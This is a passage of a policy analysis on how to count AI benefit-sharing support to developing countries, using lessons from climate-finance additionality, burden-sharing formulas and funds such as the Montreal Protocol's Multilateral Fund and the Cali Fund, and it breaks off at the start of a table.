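Money from governments can also go to organisations in the global North. Mail & Guardian's *Loss and damage climate fund* (2023) reports that Britain gave Africa at least $8.3 billion of climate finance over 12 years, and that nearly two thirds went to companies and organisations based in the global North. Carbon Brief and The Continent, a pan-African newspaper, reached this finding by analysing more than 10,600 payments. Consultancies such as KPMG and PwC received more than $1 billion. In Nigeria and Ghana, over 90% of the money went to such consultancies.

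The location of a head office shows who received the money, but not where they spent it. For example, a British consultancy may employ Ghanaian engineers. UN agencies and other multilateral bodies received nearly $3 billion of the total, and the two thirds may include some of these bodies. The analysis does not show that African governments had to hire these firms, so this is not necessarily tied aid in the formal sense.

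Still, the choice of supplier can reduce what recipients get. Faten Aggad, who teaches at South Africa's Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance, said that hiring consultancies can make an aid project up to 30% more expensive. At that rate, $1 million pays for about $770,000 of work. British taxpayers have still given up the full $1 million, so the added expense reduces the recipient's benefit but not the provider's effort. AI training could easily have the same problem, with most of the budget paying foreign consultants. Providers should therefore name the organisation that receives each payment and the country where it does the work.

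### Free public releases

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. A company could overstate the value of such a release by counting what it spent on training. If training cost $500 million and 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, the company might claim to have given them $400 million, even though it trained the model for its own reasons and putting the files online costs very little.

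The benefit is real but unevenly spread. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes in a foreword to Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues' *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) that an open licence does not make a system accessible to those who need it most. They may lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it. Certification can't yet settle which releases deserve credit, because the international alliance that certifies "digital public goods" (open software, data and content that meet its standards) had not recognised any AI system when Marwala wrote.

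The release itself should therefore count as zero, but any money the provider spends to make the model usable in developing countries should count. The provider might, for example, adapt it to local languages, pay for computers to run it on, or train people to maintain it. A model built specifically for developing countries, such as a speech system for a language with no commercial market, should count at its full cost, even if anyone can download it.

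The strongest objection is that this rewards credits and hosted access over freely released models, which are the better gift. A country can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, whereas credits expire and a company can withdraw access. Someone who cares about technological self-determination would probably choose the weights. The company may also have lost sales by giving the model away, which is a sacrifice even though nobody can measure it. As with internet cables, a separate line for free releases would show them without adding an arbitrary sum to the total.

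### Agreeing on prices before the first gift

The vaccine donors argued about how to price doses after many had already bought them, when each could work out how a given rule would affect its own total. Parties to an AI commitment should agree on a list of reference prices before anyone gives anything. An independent body could update the list every year from what customers pay, much as Gavi supplied the average price for vaccines. The list should have a separate entry for each type of processor and subscription, because a single average would let donors of the cheapest product claim too much, as Japan may have done.

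The recipient's benefit is then the quantity it used times the reference price. The provider's effort is the extra cost of supplying that quantity, including any sales it had to turn away. The lower of the two should count towards the commitment. In the credits example, that is $6 million. For the engineers, it is $400,000, so a provider would gain nothing by sending expensive staff to do work that a local firm could do for less.

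Companies will be reluctant to reveal their costs. Similarly, a few vaccine donors could not publish the value of their donations without revealing confidential prices. A low default value, such as 10% of the reference price, would let companies keep their costs private. A company whose costs were higher could show its accounts to an auditor and claim more.

Two conditions from the later vaccine rules are also worth copying: the recipient should have asked for the gift and should have enough time to use it. Credits should therefore last at least as long as the project they are meant to support.

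Accounting rules will need to distinguish carefully between spare capacity and capacity built for developing countries, because the latter counts at full cost. Some governments told the OECD that they could not easily separate surplus vaccine doses from those bought for donation, because they had ordered extra doses partly with donation in mind. A company with an unused data centre could similarly claim afterwards that it had always intended part of it for Africa. Capacity should count at full cost only if the company promised it in writing before placing the order.

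## Testing whether support is additional

Even if a provider labels a gift correctly and values it cautiously, the gift may leave poorer countries no better off overall. Additionality is the extent to which support exceeds what the provider would have given or invested without the promise. If a government takes $10 million from a malaria programme to pay for AI training for nurses, its AI support rises by $10 million but its total aid stays the same.

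The climate treaty of 1992 calls for "new and additional" financial resources. Negotiators repeated the phrase in Copenhagen in 2009 and in Cancún in 2010 but never defined it. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021), in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion "New and Additional"?*, report that some providers think the phrase applied only to a first $30 billion, due by 2012, while most countries and observers think it also covers the later $100 billion. The disagreement persists in recent submissions to the UNFCCC's Standing Committee on Finance. According to UNCTAD, all but one of the developing countries said that climate finance must be additional, while most providers did not mention additionality.

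### Four meanings of "new and additional"

Providers must tell the UN how they define "new and additional" finance. The UNFCCC's *Common practices regarding climate finance definitions, reporting and accounting methods* sorts the answers of the 24 parties that the treaty obliges to provide finance into four definitions.

A hypothetical donor illustrates how much the tests differ. In 2009 it had a national income of $800 billion and gave $4 billion in aid. Today its income is $1,000 billion and it gives $5 billion, of which it labels $2 billion as climate finance. It obligated all of the climate finance this year, including $0.3 billion from a separate climate fund. The following year the government moves $0.5 billion from health projects into the climate fund and changes nothing else.

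| What counts as "new and additional" | Parties using it | This year | After the move from health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything newly obligated or paid out in the year | 14 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Anything above an earlier level of development finance, usually that of 2009 | 6 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Anything above 0.7% of national income | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Money from a separate fund | 1 | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

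A provider will always meet the most popular definition of additional support, because each year's budget counts as new. The definition only stops a government from reporting last year's money again, and UNCTAD notes that critics call such definitions tautological. Both this definition and the separate fund let the donor report an extra $0.5 billion that it took from clinics. A separate fund could still be a good source of additional money if it had its own income, such as a tax on air tickets, and if the government didn't cut ordinary aid as the fund grew.

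The 0.7% threshold is the aid target that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1970. Its advantage is that nobody chose it to suit the climate accounts. But the United States and Switzerland never accepted the target, and it ignores whether a donor's aid is rising or falling. A donor that doubles its aid from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income can count none of it as additional, while one that cuts its aid from 1% to 0.8% can still count the portion above 0.7%.

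The 2009 level is the most useful of the four because using it exposes the transfer from health. Its weakness is that it measures support in dollars, so the constructed donor's extra $1 billion counts as an increase even though its effort stayed at 0.5% of its income.

### What the donor would have done anyway

All four definitions stand in for a comparison that nobody can make, between what a donor gave and what it would have given without the promise. Suppose the finance minister had planned to cut aid from $5 billion to $4 billion, and the climate promise persuaded the cabinet to keep it at $5 billion. The promise then added $1 billion. In the statistics, though, total aid is flat and more of it has a climate label, which looks just like diversion. UNCTAD concedes this in a footnote. Asking the officials would not settle the question, because they have an interest in the answer and may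 not know it themselves.

An upper limit is easier to find. If a donor's total support has risen by $1 billion since the base year, at most $1 billion of its climate finance can have come on top of the base-year level, however it labels its projects. This limit assumes only that without the promise the donor would have given at least as much as it did in the base year. That seems fairly safe for the decade after 2009, when donors' economies were growing, but it is much less safe when governments are cutting aid for other reasons.

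Mitchell and colleagues at the Center for Global Development applied the method to 2018. They added up aid, official finance on less concessional terms (including export credits), and payments into multilateral bodies. This sum rose by $29.0 billion, from $178 billion in 2009 to $207 billion in 2018. They then added $14.6 billion of mobilised private finance, generously assuming there was none in 2009, which brought the total increase to $43.6 billion. The OECD reported $78.9 billion of climate finance for 2018, so at least 45% of the official figure was not additional.

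The limit is too high in one respect, because the rise includes increases of $7.5 billion for hosting refugees in donor countries and $3.5 billion for scholarships and student costs there. Without those, the rise is $32.6 billion.

The figure may be too low in two other respects. First, Canada, Spain and the United States together provided $12.1 billion less than in 2009, which cancels out part of the $41.1 billion increase elsewhere. That is fair for a promise the donors made jointly, but the net figure doesn't show how much individual donors increased their finance. Germany's rose by $17.4 billion. Second, the method counts what governments pay into development banks, whereas the official climate total counts what the banks pay out. The banks can lend more to recipients without asking donors for more money, so the extra lending costs today's taxpayers nothing. According to UNCTAD, in 2009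 multilateral bodies paid out 1.1 times as much aid as DAC members paid in. In 2023 they paid out 1.5 times as much.

UNCTAD's own calculation uses the banks' payments, and its result depends almost entirely on what it leaves out. Development finance attributable to developed countries rose by $160 billion between 2009 and 2023, more than all the climate finance the OECD counted for 2023. The rise was $86 billion after adjusting for inflation, and about $13 billion after also excluding refugee costs and aid to Ukraine.

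### How much climate finance passed

*Seeing Double* (Hattle, 2023), a report for the charity CARE, gives the longest run of results. It applies two tests to the $295 billion in public climate finance that 23 countries reported for 2011 to 2020. Under the strong test, only money above 0.7% of national income counts as additional. Under the weak test, anything above the country's development finance in 2009 counts. Only 7% of the money passed the strong test, and 48% passed the weak one. UNCTAD mistakenly gives the second figure as 52%, which is the share that failed.

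The labels "strong" and "weak" fit the totals better than they fit individual countries. The Netherlands provided an average of $5 per inhabitant a year that passed the strong test and nothing that passed the weak one, because it had been above 0.7% and was giving less than before. All of Britain's climate finance passed the weak test, but hardly any passed the strong one.

Climate finance can also easily pass the tests for unrelated reasons. Between 2019 and 2020, the amount passing the weak test rose from $17 billion to $25 billion, although reported climate finance grew by only about $1 billion. Much of the difference came from pandemic aid, which raised total aid and so allowed more climate finance to pass. This is a reason to treat the 48% as a maximum.

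Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, repeated the upper-limit calculation for 2022, the year donors first met the goal. Total finance was $67.2 billion higher than in 2009, so up to 63% of the climate finance they estimated for 2022 could count as additional. But total finance fell from 0.45% to 0.44% of donors' national income, so none of the climate finance was additional by that measure.

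| Test | Years | Reported climate finance | Amount that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattle, above 0.7% of national income | 2011–20 | $295 billion | $20 billion (7%) |
| Hattle, above the 2009 level | 2011–20 | $295 billion | $141 billion (48%) |
| Mitchell and colleagues, above the 2009 level | 2018 | $78.9 billion | At most $43.6 billion (55%) |
| Mitchell and Wickstead, above the 2009 level in dollars | 2022 | $106.8 billion | At most $67.2 billion (63%) |
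| Mitchell and Wickstead, above the 2009 share of national income | 2022 | $106.8 billion | None |

None of these tests shows where the rest of the money came from. Some of it may be existing projects relabelled as climate aid, which takes nothing from other aid, and some may have been diverted from schools and hospitals. Either explanation fits the figures for Japan and France. Japan reported over $9 billion of bilateral climate aid in 2018, though its total bilateral aid had barely grown since 2009. France reported $4 billion, while its total bilateral aid had grown by just under $1 billion over the same period.

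Eco-Business' *Rich countries met US$100 billion climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, a republished Carbon Brief article, reports that the Center for Global Development traced at least $6.5 billion of 2022's record increase in climate finance to money diverted from other bilateral aid. That finding depends on how one treats support for Ukraine. Bilateral finance, excluding refugee costs, rose by $10.3 billion that year. Climate finance rose by $9.7 billion and support for Ukraine by $17 billion, so everything else must have shrunk by about $16 billion. If the new money was for Ukraine, the increase in climate finance came out of existing aid, but if it was for climate projects, the support for Ukraine did. The center chose to set Ukraine aside as an emergency, which is reasonable.

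UNCTAD finds that aid without a climate aim fell from 0.31% of donors' national income in 2009 to 0.25% in 2023, again excluding refugee costs and aid to Ukraine. Part of that fall must be relabelling, since donors now put climate markers on projects they would once have left unmarked. Total aid on the same basis is a safer guide because labels can't affect it. It also fell, from 0.33% to 0.30%, while climate's share of it grew.

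Diversion is not always a loss. Joe Thwaites of NRDC told Carbon Brief that it depends on where the money comes from and where it goes, and gave the example of moving support from fossil fuels to clean energy. The think tank ODI found that much of the reclassified money had come from sectors such as energy and transport. A country may prefer a solar plant to the gas plant it would otherwise have received, but it should at least know that the money replaces other support rather than adding to it.

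### One project, two targets

Much of the argument about additionality would disappear if each dollar counted only once. At present, a climate project counts as aid if a government funds it through a grant or a cheap enough loan and it is at least partly meant for development. The donor can then report it towards both the 0.7% aid target and the climate goal. A country that owes $7 billion under the first and $2 billion under the second can therefore meet both with $7 billion of aid, as long as $2 billion of it goes to climate projects. It would need $9 billion if each dollar counted only once.

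UNCTAD sets out several ways to end this double counting. The most direct is a rule that money counted towards one target cannot count towards the other. Donors would still design projects with two aims but divide the cost between the targets in proportion. Another is to send more money through the UN's dedicated climate funds, where it would be clearly separate from ordinary aid. Those funds paid out only about $1.6 billion in 2023, less than 1% of the climate finance that developing countries received.

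Donors could also use instruments that do not qualify as aid, such as loans on near-market terms. Non-concessional finance has already grown from 10% of climate-related commitments in 2009 to 40% in 2022. Using such loans solves the accounting problem at the recipients' expense. Kenya's government counts climate loans as domestic finance in its national climate plan because Kenya will repay them. Donors could burden recipients less by re-lending special drawing rights, the reserve assets that the IMF issues to its members, which in most cases would not count as aid.

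UNCTAD prefers the rule against double counting but admits that it would be politically very hard to adopt, since donors already resist a common definition. Its fallback is to reduce the harm by having donors publish the expected effect of each project on both climate and development. A project with a climate label but no climate benefit would then look like poor value.

Even a strict rule would not stop a donor from cutting $500 million of health aid and spending it on climate instead. But the donor would then report $500 million less for health and $500 million more for climate, so everyone could see the diversion.

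An AI commitment would add a third target, so a $10 million chatbot that warns farmers about drought could count as aid, climate finance and AI support. The parties to an AI agreement cannot change what the DAC counts as aid, so they cannot completely ban counting one project toward several targets. They can require each provider to disclose every other target toward which it has reported the project, and the amount. They should count only the AI component of a project anyway, and doing so already provides the split that UNCTAD proposes.

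### Moving aid from health to AI

Governments are promising AI support while aid budgets are falling. A minister who has made such a promise and has no new money will look for funds in the existing budget. Health is an obvious place to look because it is the largest programme in many countries.

A government that gives $5 billion a year in aid, including $50 million for AI, could cut the total to $4 billion and still raise AI support to $250 million by taking the extra $200 million from health. Its AI report would show support growing fivefold, but unless it also listed total aid, it would not show that recipients were getting $1 billion a year less.

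The government could argue that the finance ministry wanted to cut aid to $3.8 billion and spared $200 million only because of the AI promise. As with the climate example, no outsider can check this. The case also shows the limits of a baseline taken from years when aid was higher. If total aid has to rise before AI support can count as new, almost no government would pass today, and one that protected its AI money would score the same as one that did nothing.

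Governments that can raise their total aid should be able to promise new support. Those that cannot should be able to promise to reallocate existing aid, provided they describe it as reallocation and the recipient has agreed to the change. The recipient should decide which aid it would give up. A health ministry may want diagnostic software more than another vehicle, but it is less likely to want it more than malaria drugs.

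Recipients can undo additionality as well. If a foreign donor pays for a university's computing centre, the national treasury may cancel the one it was about to fund. The donor has made a real effort, but the country has no more computing than before. Velasco and colleagues suggest that outside money should speed up programmes a country has already agreed on, without replacing its own spending, and would require some domestic funding. That is sensible for richer recipients, but the poorest countries may have no domestic AI budget to protect, and requiring matching funds could divert money from health.

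### Data centres a company would have built anyway

Suppose a company announces a $500 million data centre in a middle-income country as its contribution to sharing the benefits of AI. If it would have built the same centre without the commitment, none of it is additional, however useful it may be. If the commitment led the company to build earlier, make the centre larger or choose a poorer country, only that change is additional.

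Governments already make causal claims of this kind. The UK government's *International climate finance KPI 12 methodology* sets out to measure private money mobilised "as a result of" British climate funding. A company reporting its own investment has to show the same causal link, but no public body is involved in the deal to question its claim. Three kinds of evidence could help, though a determined company could distort each one.

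**Earlier plans.** If the company had told shareholders about the data centre, bought the land or applied for a grid connection before talks on the commitment began, the promise did not cause the project. This is the easiest test to run, and evidence of an earlier plan is the hardest to dispute. Finding no such evidence proves little, because a company can keep its plans vague or hold back an announcement until the signing ceremony. An auditor should start with land purchases and applications for power, which are harder to hide than press releases.

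**Expected return.** A company normally invests when it expects to earn more than some minimum rate, say 12% a year. If a $500 million data centre's expected profits, discounted at 12%, are worth $560 million today, it would have been worth building without a promise. If they are worth $375 million, the company is giving up $125 million, which is the most it could claim as additional support. But the company makes the forecast and can easily make the investment look less profitable than it is. It can raise its minimum rate, leave out tax breaks and future customers, or have the local subsidiary pay a high price for the parent's software so that the profits appear elsewhere. An auditor should use the forecast that the company gave its own board or its lenders, and compare it with actual profits after five years.

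**Similar markets.** Suppose a company's capacity in the country grows from 20 to 50 megawatts, while in comparable countries without a commitment it grows from 20 to 40. It seems that 20 of the 30 added megawatts would have come anyway, so about 10 are additional. The result depends heavily on who picks the comparable countries, so the parties should name them in advance. A company could also widen the gap by moving a planned project from one of those countries to the one with the commitment, which would add nothing to the region's capacity. Good comparisons will be scarce in Africa because the continent has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a figure Velasco and colleagues cite.

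Together, these tests are better at ruling out investments than at valuing those that remain. A company that passes all three has made a plausible case for a concession like the $125 million, but not for the $500 million.

### Fixing the baseline before signature

The parties should fix each provider's baseline before anyone signs. If they leave it until later, as the climate negotiators did, every provider will know which base year makes its increase in support look largest. A single base year is also risky because it may be unusual. In 2009 governments and development banks were lending heavily to counter the financial crisis, which may explain part of the later fall in export credits from Canada and the United States. An average of the last three years for which figures were already public when talks began is a steadier baseline, and a government cannot lower it by cutting aid just before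 the signing.

The baseline needs two figures, one for AI support and one for total aid, both excluding the cost of hosting refugees in the provider's own country. Inflation-adjusted money is the best unit. Without the adjustment, support that only kept pace with rising prices would count as an increase. If support were measured as a share of national income, a provider could appear more generous because its economy had shrunk. The share is still worth publishing beside the total, since it shows effort better than any other figure.

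New support is then the increase in AI support or the increase in total aid, whichever is smaller. Suppose a government's baseline is $5 billion of aid, including $50 million for AI, and three years later it gives $5.1 billion, including $300 million for AI. AI support has risen by $250 million and total aid by $100 million, so the government can report $100 million as new and $150 million as reallocated. The original $50 million counts as neither. If the government also wants to claim the $100 million as new climate finance, it has to divide the sum between the two promises.

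An emergency can distort this calculation by raising total aid and hiding cuts to other recipients, as the war in Ukraine did in 2022. Providers should publish total aid with and without their largest recipient. If one total rises while the other falls, readers should trust the lower one.

For companies, the baseline should cover the donations and discounts they gave to developing countries before the talks. Commercial investment should go in a separate list, at full value, and not count toward the total. If a company has published its forecast and an auditor has confirmed that it accepted a lower return, it could add that concession to the total. Most companies probably won't do this, because publishing the forecast would show competitors what they expect to earn.

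## Who pays and who may claim the credit

A baseline shows how much a provider has increased its support, but not how much it owed. Climate negotiators never settled how much each country owed, and their counting rules let providers claim credit for money that others contributed. Both problems will be harder to solve for AI because companies are making promises alongside governments.

### The countries that owe climate finance

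An annex to the 1992 climate treaty lists the parties that must provide finance. The current list, which UNCTAD reproduces, has 23 countries and the European Union. All the countries are in western Europe except the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Negotiators based the list on the OECD's membership in 1992, so it leaves out South Korea, Singapore and Qatar, whose average incomes are now higher than those of Greece or Portugal. The other parties cannot add a country without that country's approval. Turkey was on the original list but persuaded the other parties to remove it in 2001.

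The $100 billion goal did not set a share for each developed country. In 2020 the countries together fell $16.7 billion short by the OECD's count, but no one could say which of them owed the missing money. A government that had given very little could blame the others, and one that had given a lot got no formal recognition.

Governments could have fixed this when they negotiated the successor goal of $300 billion. Developing countries asked for a formula to share the burden, while some developed countries wanted more countries to pay. Pettinotti, Tan and Watson (2025), in *The New Collective Quantified Goal decision*, show that earlier drafts had options for both but the final text has neither. They also find its wording weaker than in 2009, when developed countries "committed" to a goal. In 2024 all parties set the goal together, with developed countries "taking the lead". As Kowalzig and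 colleagues point out, the decision does not specify what proportion of the $300 billion counts as taking the lead. If developed countries paid $160 billion and others paid $140 billion, developed countries could still say they had led.

The decision also does not settle whether support from China and other developing countries counts towards the $300 billion or comes on top of it. These countries may contribute voluntarily and do not have to report what they give. If China gave $10 billion and it counted towards the goal, developed countries could meet the goal by paying $290 billion. If it came on top, they would still owe the full $300 billion, and recipients would get $310 billion.

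The United States is an example of a large provider leaving a collective promise. It ended all its climate finance in January 2025 and cancelled $4 billion of outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, according to the tracking project Climate Funds Update. It also left the partnerships that help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal, and Germany, Japan, Britain and the EU are now doing more in them.

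Pettinotti and colleagues explain that the $300 billion goal was set by a decision under the Paris Agreement, so the United States may have freed itself from the goal by leaving the agreement. The 1992 treaty would still oblige it to provide some finance, but it has since moved to leave that treaty too. Because the United States was never assigned a share of the goal, there is no official figure for what it has stopped paying, and no rule on whether other contributors should make up the difference.

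Governments had much the same argument over money for nature at a UN biodiversity conference in Armenia in October 2026. They eventually agreed that countries wishing to join the list of donors could "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Confidentiality may help a government consider joining without a row at home. But signalling interest commits a country to nothing, and outsiders will not know which countries have done so.

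### Individual bills in the ozone treaty

Governments have agreed on individual shares before. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries stop using the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every three years they agree on a total, which was $965 million for 2024–26. They divide it among the industrialised countries using the UN's scale of assessments, the formula that sets each member's share of the UN budget. The formula is based mainly on national income, and no country pays more than 22% of the fund's total.

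The fund pays only for extra costs. If a refrigerator factory spends $3 million switching to a safer coolant, but $1 million of that replaces machines that were already worn out, the fund would cover up to $2 million. An agreed list of eligible costs limits arguments over each factory. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects.

The fund's treasurer regularly publishes a table showing what each country agreed to pay, has paid and still owes. A country can pay part of its share by running projects itself, but those projects must meet the fund's rules. The fund cannot force countries to pay, and Russia and some other former Soviet states built up large arrears. Still, anyone can look up how much each country has paid and owes, which is impossible for the $100 billion goal.

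The ozone negotiators had an easier job than AI negotiators will have. The chemicals to be replaced were known, so experts could estimate how much money was needed. No comparable estimate exists for sharing AI, and countries disagree about what sharing should achieve. Parties to an AI commitment will therefore have to bargain over the total. They could still divide that total by a formula and publish any overdue contributions.

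### Dividing an AI bill among three countries

Suppose three countries jointly promise AI support worth $1 billion a year. The AI leader has a large economy and most of the AI companies. The AI buyer has a large economy but few AI companies. The data-centre host is a smaller country with cheap electricity and 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, of which the leader's companies own 9. The table shows each country's figures and its resulting bill. All the numbers are invented.

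| Basis for the shares | AI leader | AI buyer | Data-centre host |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $20 trillion; pays $500 million | $15 trillion; pays $375 million | $5 trillion; pays $125 million |
| Revenue of its AI companies | $160 billion; pays $800 million | $30 billion; pays $150 million | $10 billion; pays $50 million |
| Computing capacity on its territory | 30 gigawatts; pays $600 million | 8 gigawatts; pays $160 million | 12 gigawatts; pays $240 million |
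| Computing capacity its companies own | 39 gigawatts; pays $780 million | 8 gigawatts; pays $160 million | 3 gigawatts; pays $60 million |

National income measures ability to pay. Statistical offices already publish it, and a government is unlikely to distort its national accounts to save money on AI support. But national income doesn't reflect who profits from AI, so the buyer pays $375 million although its companies earn less than a fifth as much as the leader's.

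AI revenue fits the idea of sharing AI's benefits better but is much harder to measure. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the price by 10%, it could count only the increase as AI revenue, or all of the software's sales, or none of them. It can also book the revenue in a subsidiary abroad.

Computing capacity is a physical quantity that inspectors can estimate from a data centre's electricity use. Charging the country that hosts the computers would be unfair, because most of the profits go abroad. Charging the owner's country avoids this and produces almost the same bills as charging by revenue. But governments may want to keep some capacity secret, and companies could move their computers to a country outside the agreement.

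If the largest contributor withdrew, as the United States did on climate, the commitment would lose half its money with shares based on national income and four-fifths with shares based on AI revenue. The Multilateral Fund limits this dependence by capping each country's share at 22%, although a cap at that level requires at least five payers to cover the full amount.

National income therefore seems the best basis for governments' shares, although it is hard on the buyer. If the buyer refused to sign, shares could be based equally on income and AI revenue, which would cut its bill to $262.5 million and raise the leader's to $650 million. The commitment should name each payer and its share, and an independent treasurer should publish what each has paid and still owes. If a payer leaves, its unpaid share should stay in the published accounts until the others decide whether to cover it or lower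 the total.

The parties also need a rule for adding payers, because a fixed list would go out of date, as the climate list has. They could agree that a country starts to pay, at a reduced rate at first, once its income per head has stayed above a certain level for three years. Countries just below that level will resist the rule, but it is easier to accept before anyone knows exactly which countries will cross the threshold and when. Poorer countries could still contribute voluntarily, but their contributions should not reduce the other payers' shares.

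### Payments from companies

Governments do not own most advanced AI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that private companies lead its development and that market incentives discourage them from investing in poorer countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone still has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It acknowledges that this leaves open who has to deliver the benefit, since human rights duties originally fell mainly on states. Two existing schemes show how companies could pay a share.

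The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away part of any enormous future profit. In their illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

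If world output is $120 trillion, a company starts paying when its yearly profit reaches $120 billion, which very few companies have ever earned. A company earning $150 billion would pay $300 million, and one earning $2 trillion would pay about $171 billion. The clause is a sensible precaution against a future in which one company earns a large part of the world's income. Until then it would raise little or nothing, so it cannot fund a training programme next year.

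Governments set up the Cali Fund under the UN's biodiversity treaty, and it opened in February 2025. Drug, cosmetics, plant-breeding and other companies develop products using genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, which they can download free from public databases. In return, the fund invites them to start paying for nature conservation straight away.

According to *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's guide for companies, a large company should pay 1% of its yearly profit or 0.1% of its revenue. A company is large if it meets two of three conditions: assets of at least $20 million, revenue of at least $50 million and profit of at least $5 million.

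By 20 October 2026 the fund had received $7,085. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) names the three companies that paid: Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged a total of $3,571. The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. A single company with $50 million of revenue, paying the 0.1% rate, would have given seven times as much as all three together.

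The main reason is that payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had passed, or was discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also want assurances about how the fund will use the money, and they worry about paying twice. A company that pays the full rate gets a certificate that it owes nothing more under the scheme for that year, but individual countries may not recognise the certificate.

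Drug companies also object to the design. Their international federation says that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how researchers use genetic data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Companies have an interest in paying less, but it is a fair objection that the rates apply to a company's whole profit or revenue, including from products developed without the databases. In a draft decision (CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*), the president of the Armenian conference proposed keeping the rates while commissioning a study of alternatives, such as charging for particular products and services. The same draft would require the fund to hold $150 million before it could pay anything out ahead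 of the 2028 conference.

An AI scheme should not let companies choose whether their contributions are based on profit or revenue. The two Cali rates give the same result for a company whose profit is 10% of its revenue. More profitable companies will choose the revenue rate and less profitable ones the profit rate, so the fund gets the smaller amount. An AI company with $20 billion of revenue and a $5 billion loss would owe $20 million under the revenue rate and nothing under the profit rate. Since AI companies can grow for years while making losses, their contributions should depend on revenue.

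The rate also has to be high enough to raise the intended amount. At 0.1%, companies would need a combined $1 trillion in yearly AI revenue to raise $1 billion.

Landry's point about competitors suggests another condition. Companies could sign a contract that takes effect only when signatories account for, say, 60% of the industry's revenue. No company would then have to pay while most of its rivals paid nothing. Companies that stayed out could still undercut the signatories, so a levy on every large AI company would work better, if governments were willing to impose one. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about what the US government could offer other countries in AI negotiations, suggests that payers place valuable assets with a third party in advance and lose them if they break the agreement.

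The Cali Fund's guide allows companies to pay through their governments. If an AI company paid $50 million that way, the company and its government could each claim the full amount, the company as a gift and the government as support. If the payment is a levy required by law, the government should count it towards its share and the company should list it as a tax. The company should get the credit for a payment it makes by choice, even if the money passes through a ministry.

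### Credit for development bank loans

Development banks create a larger version of this problem in climate finance. The OECD estimates what percentage of each bank's resources comes from developed countries, based on their past contributions and their share of the bank's capital, including some capital they have only promised to supply in a crisis. It then multiplies the bank's climate lending by that percentage. If developed countries account for 70% of the resources of a bank that lends $10 billion for climate projects, $7 billion counts. The OECD does not also count the governments' payments into the bank, because that would count the same money twice.

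The new $300 billion goal drops this adjustment. All the climate finance the banks provide can count, including lending backed by money from China and other developing countries. Pettinotti and colleagues note that it is unclear whether those countries must agree first.

Climate Funds Update reports that the banks made $85 billion of climate finance commitments in 2024, while the OECD attributed $50.5 billion to developed countries. Counting the whole $85 billion would have raised that year's official total by about $35 billion without any new lending. The two figures come from different compilations, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller or larger. The banks have said they will provide $120 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries by 2030, which would cover 40% of the goal.

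Even with the adjustment, a government's credit can grow without any effort on its part. According to UNCTAD, banks can pay out more than donors pay in because they borrow on financial markets, lend out the repayments from old loans, and receive money from countries that have no duty to provide climate finance. The ratio of aid paid out to contributions rose from 1.1 in 2009 to 1.5. Had it stayed at 1.1, multilateral bodies would have paid out less than $70 billion in 2023, rather than $93.9 billion. With loans on less concessional terms included, the ratio rose from 2.4 to 3.1.

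Recipients gain from this growth, and governments made it possible by supplying the capital and accepting some of the risk. But a government that has paid in nothing new should not be able to report an increase in support. For AI, the bank should be a named payer and claim the gift element of its own loans, and its member governments should not claim those loans in proportion to their shares. If a government gives a bank money specifically for AI, only the government should claim it.

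This rule may give governments less reason to increase a bank's general capital, which is often a cheap way to expand lending. The parties could reduce this drawback by publishing each bank's AI lending alongside a list of the governments that provided new capital, so that voters and recipients can see who made the lending possible.

### Credit for private investment

The OECD also divides credit for the private money that public bodies claim to have mobilised, using rules that depend on the type of finance. A government that guarantees a private loan gets credit for the whole loan. When several lenders make a loan together, the public body that arranged it gets credit for half of the private money, and all the public lenders, including the arranger, share credit for the other half in proportion to what they lent.

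Suppose a development bank arranges a $100 million loan. It lends $20 million itself, a government agency lends $20 million and private banks lend $60 million. The development bank can claim $45 million of the private money: $30 million for arranging the loan and half of the remaining $30 million. The agency can claim the other $15 million. Their claims add up to the $60 million that the private banks lent, so the rules prevent double counting as long as everyone follows them.

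The development banks publish joint figures for mobilised money using a different method from governments, so a reader who adds the two together may count the same investment twice. Two public bodies can also claim the same grant. If an aid agency gives $10 million to a fund that a development bank manages, the agency may include the money in its annual report and the bank may include it in the value of the project. OECD statisticians try to remove such overlaps from the official climate total, but they remain in press releases.

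The rules also assume that private investors will not claim credit themselves. This was reasonable for climate finance because only governments had made the promise. In AI, the private investor is often a company with its own promise to fulfil.

### One data centre, claimed three times

In a hypothetical example, a $200 million data centre is built in a lower-middle-income country, and local users get all of its capacity. A development bank lends $80 million. A private bank lends $60 million, which a foreign government guarantees. A cloud company invests the remaining $60 million and will own the centre. The development bank, the government and the company each announce "a $200 million data centre" as their contribution to sharing AI.

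| Participant | Announced | Money put in | Claim with OECD-style attribution | Counts towards an AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
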